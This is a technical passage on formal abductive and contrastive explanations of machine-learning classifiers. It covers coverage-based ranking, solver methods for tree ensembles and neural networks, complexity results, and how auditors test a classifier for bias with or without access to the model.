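A person can't be pregnant and male, or have defaulted on a loan without ever having had one. *Abductive explanations of classifiers under constraints*, by Cooper and Amgoud, shows that such constraints can create redundant explanations. In one example, a classifier outputs yes if a person is a woman or is pregnant. For a pregnant woman, both {woman} and {pregnant} are abductive explanations. But every pregnant person is a woman, so {pregnant} covers only some of the people that {woman} covers.

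The remedy is to prefer explanations with greater coverage, meaning those that match more possible inputs. One explanation ranks above another if it covers every input the other covers and at least one more, so {woman} ranks above {pregnant}. Among explanations with the same coverage, Cooper and Amgoud remove any with superfluous features and then keep only one.

As with Bob's flu medicine, leaving out impossible inputs can also add explanations. In a loan version of one of Cooper and Amgoud's examples, a classifier approves anyone who has never defaulted. Its two features record whether an applicant has ever had a loan and whether they have ever defaulted. For an applicant who has never had a loan, the only explanation is "never defaulted" if the check includes impossible inputs. If the check leaves them out, "never had a loan" becomes a second explanation, since such a person cannot have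 defaulted. Choosing by coverage removes this second explanation, because "never defaulted" applies to everyone who has never had a loan and also to borrowers who repaid.

The increase can be enormous. Suppose a record has 21 features, the votes of 20 members and the result, and a motion passes if at least ten members support it. The classifier simply returns the recorded result. If all 20 voted in favour, any ten votes guarantee "passed" once impossible records are excluded. That gives 184,756 explanations in addition to the result itself. (The paper's formula chooses from all 21 features by mistake, which would give 352,716.)

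| Decision | All inputs | Possible inputs only | Possible inputs, best coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Woman or pregnant | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Never defaulted | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Motion with 20 votes | 1 | 184,757 | 1 |
| First couple's loan | 4 | 4 | 4 |

In the last row, which has no constraints, coverage gives the same order as set inclusion because every additional feature value excludes some inputs. Choosing by coverage removes explanations that exist only because features depend on each other, and leaves all the others.

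Testing whether an explanation has the best coverage is Π₂ᵖ-complete, compared with DP for an ordinary abductive explanation. The usual test removes one feature at a time, but under constraints the remaining features may imply the removed one, so removing it has no effect. A better explanation may also share no features with the one under test, as with the ten votes and the recorded result. Finding an explanation with the best coverage takes at most one such test per feature, because each improvement reduces the number of the instance's feature values that the explanation states or implies.

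Cooper and Amgoud also propose a version that checks only the inputs in a dataset. It runs in polynomial time for any classifier, even one whose workings are unknown, but its explanations can be false. Their example classifier outputs yes if features 1 and 2 are both 1, or if features 3 and 4 are. In a sample of six inputs, none has feature 1 on and feature 2 off, so feature 1 alone wrongly appears to be enough for a yes. Similarly, a sample with no platypus in it allows the explanations that a mouse is a mammal because it feeds its young milk and that an eagle isn't because it lays eggs, although a platypus does both.

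Choosing by coverage can also mislead auditors, because the best explanation may cite a feature the classifier never uses. A classifier that counted the 20 votes and ignored the recorded result would agree with the first classifier on every possible record, so its best explanation would still be the recorded result. Auditors can leave impossible inputs out of the check if they only care about real applicants, but they have to include them to learn which features a classifier uses.

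### Letting the user decide

A user may want to say which features matter. Arenas and colleagues show how to define an order that disregards a feature, such as gender, when comparing explanations. Such an order can still rank an explanation that includes gender first. Suppose {gender, salary} and {salary, age} are both sufficient. Without gender, the first becomes {salary}, which is smaller than {salary, age}, so {gender, salary} ranks first. To exclude gender, the user has to put "x does not fix gender" in the condition of the query.

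*On the Computation of Example-Based Abductive Explanations for Random Forests* (Audemard, Lagniez and colleagues, 2024) lets the user provide reference cases whose correct class they are sure of. The best explanation matches as many cases of the input's class as possible and none of the other class. In the paper's example, the input (1,0,0,0) has three abductive explanations. The method rejects {3,4} because it matches (0,0,0,0), which the user knows to be negative. It then prefers {1,3} to {1,2} because {1,3} matches two reference cases of the right class and {1,2} matches only one.

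However, the classifier labels (0,0,0,0) as positive, so {3,4} is a valid explanation of what it does. The user disagrees with that label, and the method hides the explanation that would have revealed the disagreement. That may suit someone who wants a convincing reason, but an auditor would want to see the hidden explanation.

Deciding whether any explanation matches at least k reference cases is Σ₂ᵖ-complete, even for random forests, but only NP-complete for decision trees. In tests on 14 datasets, using forests of 100 trees and a limit of 60 seconds per instance, the program always found the best explanation in time for seven datasets but never did for images of the digits 3 and 8. Some instances had no suitable explanation, including 68 out of 100 when a fifth of the Compas training data served as reference cases.

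None of these orders guarantees a single best explanation. For the bank with 20 either-or pairs, all the explanations are equally long, so size can't rank one above another, and without constraints, neither can coverage.

Suppose the user ranks all the features, from the one they least want to see to the one they mind least. The best explanation avoids the first feature if possible, then the second if possible, and so on. The basic search from the first section finds it if it tries to drop the features in that order. For the first couple, the ranking 3, 4, 1, 2 gives {2,4}. Banning feature 2 gives {1,4}, and banning feature 4 instead gives {2,3}. Of these, {1,4} is next-best because it avoids feature 3. Opt-FOIL cannot express such a ranking for every number of features, since a chain of improvements could run through all 2ⁿ sets, but the search doesn't need to follow that chain.

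A complete ranking of the features leaves no ties, but the winning explanation depends entirely on the ranking. Any abductive explanation X can come first. If all the features outside X are listed before those in X, the search will drop the features outside X and keep the rest. Someone who sees the bank's million explanations before choosing the ranking can therefore present any of them as the best.

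## Tree ensembles and neural networks: when one explanation is already costly

Checking whether a set of features guarantees a decision takes polynomial time for a single decision tree or a linear classifier. For tree ensembles and neural networks this check is computationally hard, so finding even one explanation usually requires a solver. Testing whether that explanation is the only one takes little extra computation, but listing every explanation may be infeasible when there are many.

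*Formally Explaining Decision Tree Models with Answer Set Programming* (Takemura, Otani and Inoue, 2026) defines the two main kinds of ensemble. In a random forest, each tree votes for a class and the majority wins. In boosted trees, each leaf holds a number, and the classifier adds up one number from every tree and uses the sign of the total to choose the class. A neural network passes the features through layers of simple units. In the common ReLU type, each unit computes a weighted sum of its inputs and outputs the sum if positive and 0 otherwise.

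### Why the sufficiency check is hard

A program can search a single tree for a counterexample by examining the leaves one at a time. A counterexample for a forest must make enough trees vote the other way at once, and trees that share features may require conflicting values for those features.

In *On Explaining Random Forests with SAT*, Izza and Marques-Silva (2021) turn this into a proof by building a forest from any list of n conjunctions. Each conjunction gets a tree that votes yes if that conjunction holds, and another n − 1 trees always vote yes. If at least one conjunction holds, at least n of the 2n − 1 trees vote yes, which is a majority. If none holds, only n − 1 do.

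The couple's loan has four such conditions, one for each pair of a high enough salary and a low enough age, so its forest has seven trees. Fixing the first salary and the first age guarantees one tree's vote for approval, which with the three constant trees makes four votes out of seven, enough to approve the loan. If only the two salaries are fixed, the ages can both be too high, and then only the three constant trees vote for approval.

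If no features are fixed, the check passes exactly when the conditions together cover every possible input. Deciding that is a standard coNP-complete problem, so the check is coNP-hard for forests. It is at least as hard for boosted trees, because a forest can be turned into boosted trees by giving every yes leaf the value +1 and every no leaf −1. The check is also coNP-hard for neural networks, because their units can act as "and", "or" and "not" and so represent the same conditions.

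### How a solver answers it

To check whether a set of fixed features guarantees the class, a solver looks for a counterexample, an input that keeps the fixed values but gets another class. For a forest, Izza and Marques-Silva write a logical formula that is satisfied when the fixed features have the instance's values, each tree follows the path that the input determines, and enough trees vote for another class. If a SAT solver finds that nothing satisfies the formula, the fixed features guarantee the class. According to *Trading Complexity for Sparsity in Random Forest Explanations* (2021), one SAT call is enough for each check.

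Boosted trees add up the different numbers in their leaves, so counting votes is not enough. One approach uses a MaxSAT solver, which satisfies all the compulsory clauses and maximises the total weight of the optional ones it satisfies. The compulsory clauses describe the trees, and the weights are the numbers in the leaves, so the solver can find how far the total can move towards another class.

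An integer program can represent a ReLU network with a yes/no variable for each unit that records whether the unit is active. Once these variables are fixed, the rest of the network is linear. A network with 24 hidden units has up to 2²⁴, or about 16.8 million, combinations of active and inactive units, though a good solver rules out most of them in large groups. *Abduction-Based Explanations for Machine Learning Models* (2018) used solvers to compute explanations of neural networks.

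Work on image classifiers often uses neural network verifiers, which prove that no input in a given region gets another class. The region usually lets each free pixel change by at most a small amount ε, so the resulting explanation guarantees less than one that lets free pixels take any value. If ε grows, a necessary pixel stays necessary, but a sufficient set may stop being sufficient.

### How long one explanation takes

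The basic search now makes one solver call per feature. In their 2026 work on counterfactual explanations, Ignatiev and colleagues timed this search on 3,755 decisions from 21 datasets with 7 to 60 features. The boosted trees had 50 trees per class, each with at most three or four questions per path. The neural networks were small, with hidden layers of 16 and 8 units.

| Model | Seconds per explanation: mean, median | Features per explanation: mean, median |
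|---|---|---|
| Boosted trees | 1.53, 0.27 | 9.0, 8 |
| ReLU networks | 0.24, 0.08 | 19.7, 15 |

Every search finished within the five-minute limit. The networks took less time than the trees, but their explanations were about twice as long. These times are weak evidence about large networks, since the biggest one tested had only 1,121 trainable parameters.

Images are much more demanding. *Explaining, Fast and Slow* (2025) tested explanation methods on three image datasets, with time limits of 100, 1,000 and 10,000 seconds. The 100-second limit was for MNIST, whose images of handwritten digits have 784 pixels. A search that checks one pixel at a time can finish in that time only if each check takes less than 0.13 seconds on average.

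### What a second explanation adds

Suppose someone claims that a set X of eight features is an abductive explanation. For any classifier, checking this claim is a DP problem, because X must pass the sufficiency check and eight counterexamples, one for each feature, must show that none can be dropped. Izza and Marques-Silva prove that the problem is DP-complete for random forests.

The claim that X is the *only* explanation has the same form. X must guarantee the decision, and each of its eight features must be necessary, which requires a counterexample that differs from the instance only in that feature. These counterexamples also prove that X has no superfluous features. Verifying either claim takes nine checks, and both questions are in DP.

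With yes/no features, uniqueness is even the easier claim to verify, because eight runs of the classifier replace eight solver calls. Only the check on X itself remains hard, so the question is in coNP. Numerical features in tree ensembles need one run per interval between thresholds. A two-class model with 50 trees and at most three questions per path has at most 350 thresholds, so all eight features together need at most 358 runs. A deep network's output can rise and fall many times as one numerical feature changes, so testing that feature may still need a solver.

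The table assumes 30 features and explanations of eight features each. The mean for the boosted trees implies roughly 0.05 seconds per call, and one minute per call represents a much larger model. The last two rows use the extended test from the section on monotonic classifiers, which frees one feature from each known explanation.

| Task | Calls, at most | At 0.05 seconds per call | At one minute per call |
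|---|---|---|---|
| Find one explanation | 30 | 1.5 seconds | 30 minutes |
| Test whether it is the only one | 8 | 0.4 seconds | 8 minutes |
| If not, construct a second | 29 | 1.5 seconds | 29 minutes |
| Test whether five explanations are all | 32,768 | 27 minutes | 23 days |
| Test whether ten explanations are all | about 1.07 billion | 1.7 years | about 2,000 years |

Finding an explanation takes longer than confirming that it is the only one. At one minute per call, the search takes half an hour and the confirmation takes another eight minutes.

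Many decisions probably have several explanations but also some feature that none of them can omit. In the experiment by Ignatiev and colleagues, the median contrastive explanation had one feature for both kinds of model. A feature that forms a contrastive explanation by itself is necessary, so at least half of the decisions had a necessary feature. The experiment computed only one abductive explanation per decision, so it did not measure how many there were. A single pixel rarely decides an image's class, so for images the uniqueness test will usually show quickly that a second explanation exists.

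Other questions about further explanations reach the second level of the polynomial hierarchy. Deciding whether a given feature appears in any explanation is Σ₂ᵖ-hard for classifiers made of and-conditions, and the translation by Izza and Marques-Silva extends this result to forests. *Trading Complexity for Sparsity in Random Forest Explanations* proves that deciding whether an explanation with at most k features exists is Σ₂ᵖ-complete for forests, and *Explain Yourself, Briefly! Self-Explaining Neural Networks with Concise Sufficient Reasons* (2025) proves the same for neural networks.

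### Long lists and timeouts

The SAT-based method for listing explanations also works for tree ensembles and neural networks, but each sufficiency check requires a solver instead of the two classifier runs that are enough for a monotonic classifier. With 30 features, each new explanation of either kind takes about 31 checks, one to test the proposed split and up to 30 to remove unnecessary features. At 0.05 seconds per check, a thousand explanations take about 26 minutes.

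Some researchers list a simpler kind of explanation instead. A majority explanation guarantees the votes of particular trees that together form a majority, so a program can check each tree separately in polynomial time. Such an explanation is always sufficient, but it may contain superfluous features. Suppose a forest has three trees, where the first votes yes if z is 1, the second if z is 0, and the third if w is 1. For an input with both features at 1, fixing w alone guarantees two yes votes, one from the third tree and one from either the first or the second, depending on z. A majority explanation must guarantee the votes of the same two trees whatever the other features are, so it must fix z as well. On 20 datasets, Takemura and colleagues found that their logic-programming method was good at listing majority explanations but had difficulty with large forests.

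Time limits are common in this work, and what a timeout means depends on which search it interrupts. If time runs out while a program is dropping features from a set, the remaining set still guarantees the decision but may be longer than necessary. If it runs out during a uniqueness test, any check that has already passed proves that a second explanation exists; otherwise, the question stays open. If it runs out while a program is listing explanations, the number found is a minimum, which can prove that there are many explanations but not that the list is complete.

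Unfinished searches also distort averages. Ignatiev and colleagues tried to list all the closest counterexamples to the boosted trees' decisions, the inputs that get another class with the fewest changed features. Listing these raises the same problem as listing abductive explanations. The program reached its 300-second limit for 428 of the 3,755 decisions. The others had 118 closest counterexamples on average and up to 17,697. The average for all decisions is probably higher, since decisions with long lists are most likely to hit the limit.

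### Thousands of explanations for one image

Even a correct explanation made of pixels can be hard to understand. Canizales, Gopinath and colleagues (2026) therefore used concepts such as "harbour" and "forest" as the features in *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models*. They studied five image classifiers, using vocabularies of 150 to 300 concepts. They used CLIP, a model that represents images and text in the same way, to find a direction for each concept in the classifier's internal representation. They could then erase a concept from an image's representation and see whether the predicted class changed.

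A set of concepts is an abductive explanation here if keeping them preserves the class no matter which other concepts are erased, and none of them can be dropped. Checking every combination of the other concepts would take far too long, so the researchers assume that restoring an erased concept never switches the classifier from its original answer to another. Then, as with a monotonic classifier, one run with all the other concepts erased is enough to check whether a set preserves the class. They give experimental evidence for this assumption but no proof, so the explanations lack the guarantee that a solver provides.

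The images came from a dataset of animals and objects and a dataset of satellite photographs. The researchers grouped them by behaviour, such as "cars classified correctly" or "lakes mistaken for pasture", with at most 700 images per group. They compared three ways of searching:

- trying every set of one or two concepts;
- running up to 250 rounds of a hitting-set method, each of which adds at most one explanation;
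- taking the explanations from the 250 rounds and testing each of them on the other images in the group.

Each search had a ten-hour limit. The table gives the average number of explanations per image for one of the three erasure methods.

| Images | Kind of explanation | One or two concepts | 250 rounds | Shared between images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cars, correct | Abductive | 216 | 43 | 548 |
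| Cars, correct | Contrastive | 4 | 8 | 1,602 |
| Cats, correct | Abductive | 167 | 63 | 714 |
| Cats, correct | Contrastive | 48 | 7 | 337 |
| Lakes mistaken for pasture | Abductive | 4 | 195 | 10,234 |
| Lakes mistaken for pasture | Contrastive | 465 | 52 | 665 |

For the lakes, the number of abductive explanations ranges from 4 to 10,234, even though the images and the classifier are the same. The 250 rounds gave about 247 explanations of both kinds together, so the limit on rounds almost entirely determined the total. Under the researchers' assumption, each of these figures is a minimum, not the true number of explanations.

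A few explanations were nevertheless enough to give every image at least one. The researchers found these by repeatedly choosing the explanation that applied to the most images not yet covered. For each of the four behaviours they report in detail, the best erasure method needed at most five explanations to cover every image, and the next best needed at most ten.

An image counts as covered if any one of the chosen explanations applies to it, even if its other explanations use entirely different concepts, so this coverage does not reflect the thousands of explanations left out. Widely shared explanations can also be strange. For satellite photographs of annual crops, the five most widely shared included {fairy} and {coal}.

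### Which limits make the problem easier

Real models are seldom worst cases, so it helps to know which quantities, when small, make explanations easier to compute. Ordyniak, Paesani and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining Decisions in ML Models*, study this with parameterized complexity, which measures running time against a second quantity k as well as the input's size n. A problem is fixed-parameter tractable if some algorithm solves it in time f(k) × nᶜ, where c does not depend on k. With n = 1,000 and k = 10, 2ᵏ × n² is about a billion, while nᵏ, whose exponent grows with k, is 10³⁰.

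The table shows their main results for random forests.

| What is small | Finding one abductive explanation | Finding a smallest one |
|---|---|---|
| Number of trees | Polynomial for any fixed number, but the exponent grows with it | NP-hard even for one tree |
| Size of each tree | coNP-hard | coNP-hard, even for very small explanations |
| Number of trees and size of each | Fixed-parameter tractable | Fixed-parameter tractable |

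Keeping the trees small isn't enough to make explanations easy to find, even if no tree makes more than two tests. The proof builds a forest that accepts an input only if it selects k points of a graph that are all connected to each other. If the graph has no such group, the forest rejects every input, and the empty set explains any rejection. Checking whether the empty set is sufficient therefore means deciding whether such a group exists, which is a hard problem. Limiting the length of the explanation doesn't help either, because the problem is already hard for the empty set.

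A program can merge a forest of a few trees into one large tree by attaching a copy of the second tree to every leaf of the first, then repeating this with each remaining tree. Each leaf of the merged tree gets the majority class of the original leaves on its path. Three trees with eight leaves each become a tree with at most 512 leaves, but 50 trees of that size could need about 10⁴⁵. Ordyniak and colleagues leave counting and listing explanations as open problems. For the three-tree forest, though, a program can apply the methods for single trees to the merged tree, which gives at most 512 contrastive explanations.

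Even a model that is easy to read can be hard to explain formally. Ordyniak and colleagues prove that finding one abductive explanation is coNP-hard for a single list of if-then rules, even when no rule has more than three conditions.

For neural networks, a simple structure can remove most of the difficulty. *Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models* (2026) studies networks that pass each feature through its own small network and add the results. Once a program has computed how far each small network can lower the total, the methods for linear classifiers apply, including those for finding a smallest explanation and for listing all explanations.

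### Nearest-neighbour classifiers

A nearest-neighbour classifier stores labelled examples and gives each new input the majority class among the k closest ones. *Explaining k-Nearest Neighbors* (Barceló, Kozachinskiy and colleagues, 2025) shows that the difficulty of the sufficiency check depends on k and on the distance measure.

With k = 1 and yes/no features, the distance between two inputs is the number of features on which they differ. To test whether a set of fixed features guarantees the decision, a program takes each example of another class in turn and gives the free features that example's values. If some counterexample is closest to a stored example z, changing its free features to match z also gives a counterexample. Each change brings the input one step closer to z and at most one step closer to any other example, so z remains the closest. One trial per example is therefore enough.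 The same argument works for numerical features if the distance is the sum of the differences.

With k = 3, a counterexample must be close to at least two examples of another class, and these may disagree on the free features. For yes/no features, a polynomial-time check would then imply P = NP. With straight-line distance, the check can be done in polynomial time for every fixed k. Being closer to one example than to another is a linear condition on the input, because the squared terms cancel, so a program can go through the possible groups of nearest examples and solve a linear program for each.

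Finding an explanation and testing whether it is the only one take polynomial time wherever the check does. With k = 1, the sum of the differences as the distance, 100 numerical features and 5,000 examples of other classes, finding one explanation takes at most 500,000 trials. If that explanation has 15 features, testing its uniqueness takes at most 75,000 more. Finding a smallest explanation is NP-hard for every k and every distance that Barceló and colleagues consider. In their experiments with k = 1, however, solvers solved even the NP-hard problems in under two minutes for datasets with hundreds of features and thousands of examples.

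## An audit for bias: which questions need all the explanations

It may be infeasible to list every explanation for a decision made by a large forest or neural network. How much this matters depends on the purpose of the audit. Auditors often check whether a classifier uses a protected feature, meaning one that should not affect the decision, such as sex or ethnicity.

Suppose a lender's classifier approves applicants if their income is high, or if they have a guarantor and are male. A man with a high income and a guarantor gets the loan, and the decision has two abductive explanations, {income} and {guarantor, sex}. If the lender shows an auditor only the first, the auditor sees no sign that the classifier uses sex.

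### What a single explanation proves

Darwiche and Hirth (2020), in *On The Reasons Behind Decisions*, call a decision biased if changing only protected features could change it, and a classifier biased if it makes at least one biased decision. The man's approval is not biased, because a woman with the same income would also get the loan. The classifier is still biased, because it approves a man with a low income and a guarantor but rejects a woman in the same position.

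Two of their theorems connect bias to explanations:

- A decision is biased exactly when every one of its explanations contains a protected feature.
- A classifier is biased exactly when some explanation of some decision contains a protected feature.

The example has only eight possible applicants, so we can check both theorems by hand.

| Income | Guarantor | Sex | Decision | Explanations | Biased decision? |
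|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | Yes | Man | Approve | {income}, {guarantor, sex} | No |
| High | Yes | Woman | Approve | {income} | No |
| High | No | Either | Approve | {income} | No |
| Low | Yes | Man | Approve | {guarantor, sex} | Yes |
| Low | Yes | Woman | Refuse | {income, sex} | Yes |
| Low | No | Man | Refuse | {income, guarantor} | No |
| Low | No | Woman | Refuse | {income, guarantor}, {income, sex} | No |

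The first theorem holds because an explanation without sex guarantees the same decision for men and women, so {income} proves that the first man's approval is not biased. Conversely, if changing sex cannot change a decision, the other features together pass the sufficiency check, and deleting the superfluous ones leaves an explanation without sex. For the man with a low income and a guarantor, the other two features fail the check because a woman with the same values does not get the loan. Every explanation of his approval must therefore include sex.

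For the second theorem, take the explanation {guarantor, sex}. It has no superfluous features, so a guarantor alone does not guarantee approval, and the classifier must refuse some applicant who has one, such as the woman with a low income. If we change her sex, she matches {guarantor, sex}, which guarantees approval, so two applicants who differ only in sex get different decisions. The same steps produce such a pair from any explanation that contains sex. Conversely, a biased classifier makes at least one biased decision, and by the first theorem every explanation of that decision contains a protected feature.

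Each of the first man's two explanations therefore settles one question by itself. {income} proves that the decision is not biased. {guarantor, sex} proves that the classifier is biased, but not that this decision is. Confusing the two questions can mislead people in either direction. If the lender tells the woman with a low income and no guarantor only about {income, sex}, she may conclude that she was refused because of her sex, but the classifier would also have refused a man in her position.

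Even a complete list of explanations for one decision can fail to reveal a biased classifier. For four of the eight applicants, no explanation includes the applicant's sex, so an auditor could list every explanation for all four and find no sign of bias.

*A unified logical framework for explanations in classifier systems* (2021) gives an equivalent test, in which a decision is biased exactly when one of its contrastive explanations consists only of protected features. For the man with a low income and a guarantor, {sex} is a contrastive explanation. For the man with a high income, the contrastive explanations are {income, guarantor} and {income, sex}, so changing his sex would change the decision only if his income changed too.

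### Several protected features at once

The first theorem does not require all the explanations to contain the same protected feature. In an example from Darwiche and Hirth, a college admits applicants with good grades if they also meet at least one of three conditions: passing an entrance exam, being male or coming from a rich hometown. Bob is a man with good grades who comes from a rich hometown but failed the exam. The explanations for his admission are {grades, sex} and {grades, hometown}.

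If sex and hometown are both protected, Bob's admission is biased, although neither feature is necessary. Changing only one of them would not affect the decision, because the other would still get him in. The college would reject him only if both were different.

An auditor who changes one protected feature at a time would therefore miss the bias. To find it, the auditor has to try every combination of values for the protected features while keeping the other features fixed. With p yes/no protected features, this takes at most 2ᵖ − 1 further runs of the classifier, which is three for Bob and 1,023 for ten protected features. If there are many more protected features, or if some take many values, the auditor may need a solver.

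The result also depends on which features the auditor treats as protected. A classifier could ignore ethnicity but use zip codes that reveal it, and the test would find no bias unless the auditor also treated zip code as protected. Darwiche and Hirth give gender, ethnicity and zip code as examples of protected features.

### What each question costs

An auditor might ask four questions about the lender's use of sex. The table shows how hard each is to answer for three kinds of classifier, assuming that sex is a yes/no feature. The last column is for classifiers that approve whenever at least one of a list of and-conditions holds.

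| Question | Decision tree | Monotonic classifier | List of and-conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does this decision depend on sex? | One extra run | One extra run | One extra run |
| Does sex appear in any explanation of it? | Polynomial time | NP-complete | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| Does the classifier ever depend on sex? | Polynomial time | NP-complete | NP-complete |
| What are all the explanations? | As hard as listing minimal hitting sets | No output-polynomial method unless P = NP | Even the first can be hard to find |

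The first question is whether sex is a necessary feature. The auditor can answer it for any classifier by changing only the applicant's sex and running the classifier again.

The second question is whether sex is a relevant feature. Huang and colleagues give a search that answers it for monotonic classifiers without listing all the explanations. The search looks for a set of features that contains sex, passes the sufficiency check, and fails it once sex is removed. Every explanation inside such a set must contain sex, even if the set has superfluous features.

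The lender's classifier is monotonic if "male" counts as the higher value, since a change from female to male never turns an approval into a refusal. For the man with a high income and a guarantor, the search might run as follows:

1. The SAT solver proposes {sex}. This fails the check, so later proposals must add income or guarantor.
2. It proposes {income, sex}. This passes, but so does {income}, so later proposals must leave income out.
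3. It proposes {guarantor, sex}. This passes and {guarantor} fails, so sex is relevant.

If the solver had run out of proposals, that would have shown that sex was irrelevant. Huang and colleagues tested the search on monotonic neural networks trained on five datasets, with 200 questions per dataset about randomly chosen features. Searches took 1.4 to 8.3 seconds on average, depending on the dataset, and the longest took 40 seconds. No search needed more than 291 calls to the SAT solver.

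They also tested a different method on circuits with 183 to 513 features. The average time was under 25 seconds for every dataset, though one question took almost 16 minutes. Arenas and colleagues show that a fixed number of SAT calls is enough to decide relevance when the solver can work with the classifier's structure and the sufficiency check takes polynomial time.

In the tests on circuits, the randomly chosen feature was relevant for 85% to 100% of the instances, depending on the dataset. For the monotonic networks, the range was 35% to 74%. If protected features behave the same way, they will often appear in some explanation of a decision that does not depend on them. Relevance is therefore weak evidence that a particular applicant was treated unfairly.

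The third question is about the whole classifier and the second is about one decision, yet for a list of and-conditions the third is easier. The auditor can look for two inputs that differ only in sex and get different classes. Such a pair is a short proof, so the question is in NP. For a decision tree, a program can make one copy of the tree for men and one for women, then look for a leaf in each copy such that the two leaves have different classes and some applicant could reach both. A tree with n leaves has at most n² pairs to check.

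Capdevielle and Cifuentes show that, in general, checking whether a classifier ever uses a feature is closely related to checking whether two classifiers are the same. We can combine any two classifiers into one by adding a yes/no feature that determines which of them makes the decision. The combined classifier uses the new feature exactly when the original two disagree on some input. Deciding whether two lists of and-conditions ever disagree is NP-complete. (Capdevielle and Cifuentes state that deciding whether a classifier uses a feature is coNP-complete, but their proof shows this for deciding whether it never uses the feature.) Deciding whether a monotonic classifier uses a feature is also NP-complete. The construction in the section on monotonic classifiers adds one feature to a classifier built from a logical formula, and the resulting classifier uses that feature exactly when the formula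 can be true.

An auditor who finds bias will probably want to know whom it affects. *On Quantifying Literals in Boolean Logic and Its Applications to Explainable AI* (2021) shows how to derive a formula that describes all of a classifier's biased decisions. For the lender, that formula is "low income and a guarantor".

One can also count the affected inputs. For the lender, two of the eight are affected. Capdevielle and Cifuentes compute this count for decision trees with yes/no features in time quadratic in the size of the tree. They used it to rank features in trees trained on census records, and race ranked among the least important. A classifier can still be biased on a low-ranked feature, since one affected input is enough. The count also gives every combination of values the same weight, however rare it is among real applicants, so two out of eight doesn't mean that a quarter of applicants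 are affected.

Some questions about explanations remain hard even for decision trees. Capdevielle and Cifuentes prove that counting the explanations that contain a given feature is #P-complete, as hard as counting the satisfying assignments of a logical formula. Deciding whether some explanation contains every feature in a given set is NP-complete, but takes polynomial time if the size of the set is fixed. An auditor could therefore check quickly whether a tree's decision has an explanation that combines sex with marital status.

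### Whether long lists can hide bias

*Three Modern Roles for Logic in AI* (2020) points out that a decision can have exponentially many explanations, which makes it impractical to analyse the decision by listing them all. This might suggest that a lender can hide bias among explanations too numerous to check.

To make this argument as strong as possible, we can replace the lender's income test with the 20 either-or conditions from the bank in the first section. The classifier now approves anyone who meets at least one condition in each of 20 pairs, and also approves any man who has a guarantor. A man who meets all 40 conditions and has a guarantor has 1,048,577 explanations, and only one of them mentions sex. An auditor who read 1,000 of them at random would have about a one in a thousand chance of seeing it.

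An incomplete list can also make a decision look biased when it isn't. Suppose a lender requires men to pass credit check A and women to pass credit check B, and a man has passed both. The explanations for his approval are {sex, A} and {A, B}. The second proves that the decision is not biased, since the lender would have approved him as a woman too. Darwiche and Hirth use a classifier with this structure to show that an older method for computing explanations can miss the second one. An auditor who relied on that method could wrongly conclude that every explanation contains sex.

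An auditor who only reads explanations needs the complete list to show that a decision is biased, but the auditor can also run the classifier. For the man with over a million explanations, running it again with his sex changed shows that his approval does not depend on his sex. To test the classifier as a whole, the auditor can set all the other features by coin flips and compare a man and a woman with the same values. About half of such pairs get different decisions, because half have a guarantor and very few meet all 20 either-or conditions. Ten pairs, or 20 runs, have about a 99.9% chance of revealing the bias.

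Testing random pairs works less well when the bias is rare. If sex mattered only for applicants who met 30 particular conditions, about one random pair in a billion would show it, and the auditor would need a solver and access to the model. That search can be hard because the bias is rare and the classifier is complicated, and it would be no easier if every decision had only one explanation.

The difficulty of listing every explanation does block an audit of the list itself. A lender might claim to have disclosed every set of facts that would have guaranteed an approval, and an auditor can confirm this only with a proof that the list is complete. The same difficulty affects a claim about how many of the explanations mention sex, although a program can sometimes count explanations without listing them. An auditor doesn't need to settle either claim to find out whether the classifier discriminates.

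### Auditing without the model

Many lenders keep their models secret, but an auditor who can submit inputs and see the decisions can still change an applicant's sex and compare the results. Verifying an explanation this way is much harder. If there are 30 other yes/no features, the auditor would have to try all 2³⁰ combinations of them (about 1.07 billion) to be certain that {income} guarantees approval, because the last one could be the exception.

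Random queries give a weaker assurance. If 1% of the inputs that match an explanation get a different class, 300 random queries have about a 95% chance of finding at least one of them. If the share is one in a million, 300 queries will almost certainly find none.

An auditor who cannot choose the inputs has even less information. *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard* (Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg, 2024) studies an auditor who sees only a random sample of people, with the decision and explanation each received. Each explanation consists of a region around the person's data and a simple rule that should match the classifier inside that region. For example, in "income over 40,000 and age under 60 guarantee approval", the region is everyone who meets the two conditions, and the rule is to always approve. The auditor wants to estimate the share of explanations whose rule disagrees with the classifier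 for more than a fraction γ of the people in the region.

The amount of data this takes depends mainly on λ, the smallest share of the population that falls within any explanation's region. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg give a method for which the required number of people is, up to constants and logarithms,

1/ε₂² + 1/(λ γ² ε₁²),

where ε₁ is the tolerance for errors in γ and ε₂ is the tolerance for errors in the estimated share. They also prove that no method can do much better in the worst case. For any auditor, there are a classifier and a set of explanations for which a sample much smaller than 1/λ leads to a wrong estimate at least a third of the time.

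Long explanations can match very few people. If features were independent coin flips, an explanation with eight of them would match one person in 256, and one with 20 would match about one in a million. For the longer one, the auditor might need millions of records to find even a few matches. Explanations that approximate the classifier with a linear rule can be even worse. In one of the paper's examples, with data in d dimensions, any such explanation for certain points either is wrong for at least a sixth of its region or covers at most 3^(1−d) of the population. With 20 dimensions, that limit is less than one person in a billion.

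Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg conclude that groups of users who pool their decisions and explanations can never guarantee that the explanations are trustworthy, and that only an auditor with more access to the model could. They make an exception for tables with few features, where tools such as Anchors choose regions that cover many people. A simple loan application may well be one of these. Their result is about estimating how often explanations are wrong, and does not prevent an auditor with query access from testing whether a decision depends on sex. An auditor who has only past records, however, needs two applicants who match on everything except sex to run that test, and such pairs are rare when there are many features.

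### Proofs about a hidden model

Query access is also weak because the lender may answer the auditor with a different model from the one it uses for customers. *ExpProof* (Yadav, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) addresses this with two cryptographic tools. The lender first publishes a commitment, a string that ties it to one set of model weights without revealing them. With each decision, it then supplies a zero-knowledge proof, which lets the customer verify that the lender computed both the decision and the explanation from the committed weights, and reveals nothing else about them.

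The explanations come from LIME, a heuristic tool that samples inputs near the instance and fits a linear model to the classifier's outputs. A lender could manipulate LIME by choosing a convenient sample, so the sample depends on two random numbers, one from the lender and one from the customer. The proof doesn't repeat the whole calculation, because checking that a linear model is the best fit takes less computation than finding it. In tests with neural networks and the standard version of LIME, generating a proof took at most 1.5 minutes and checking it took at most 0.12 seconds.

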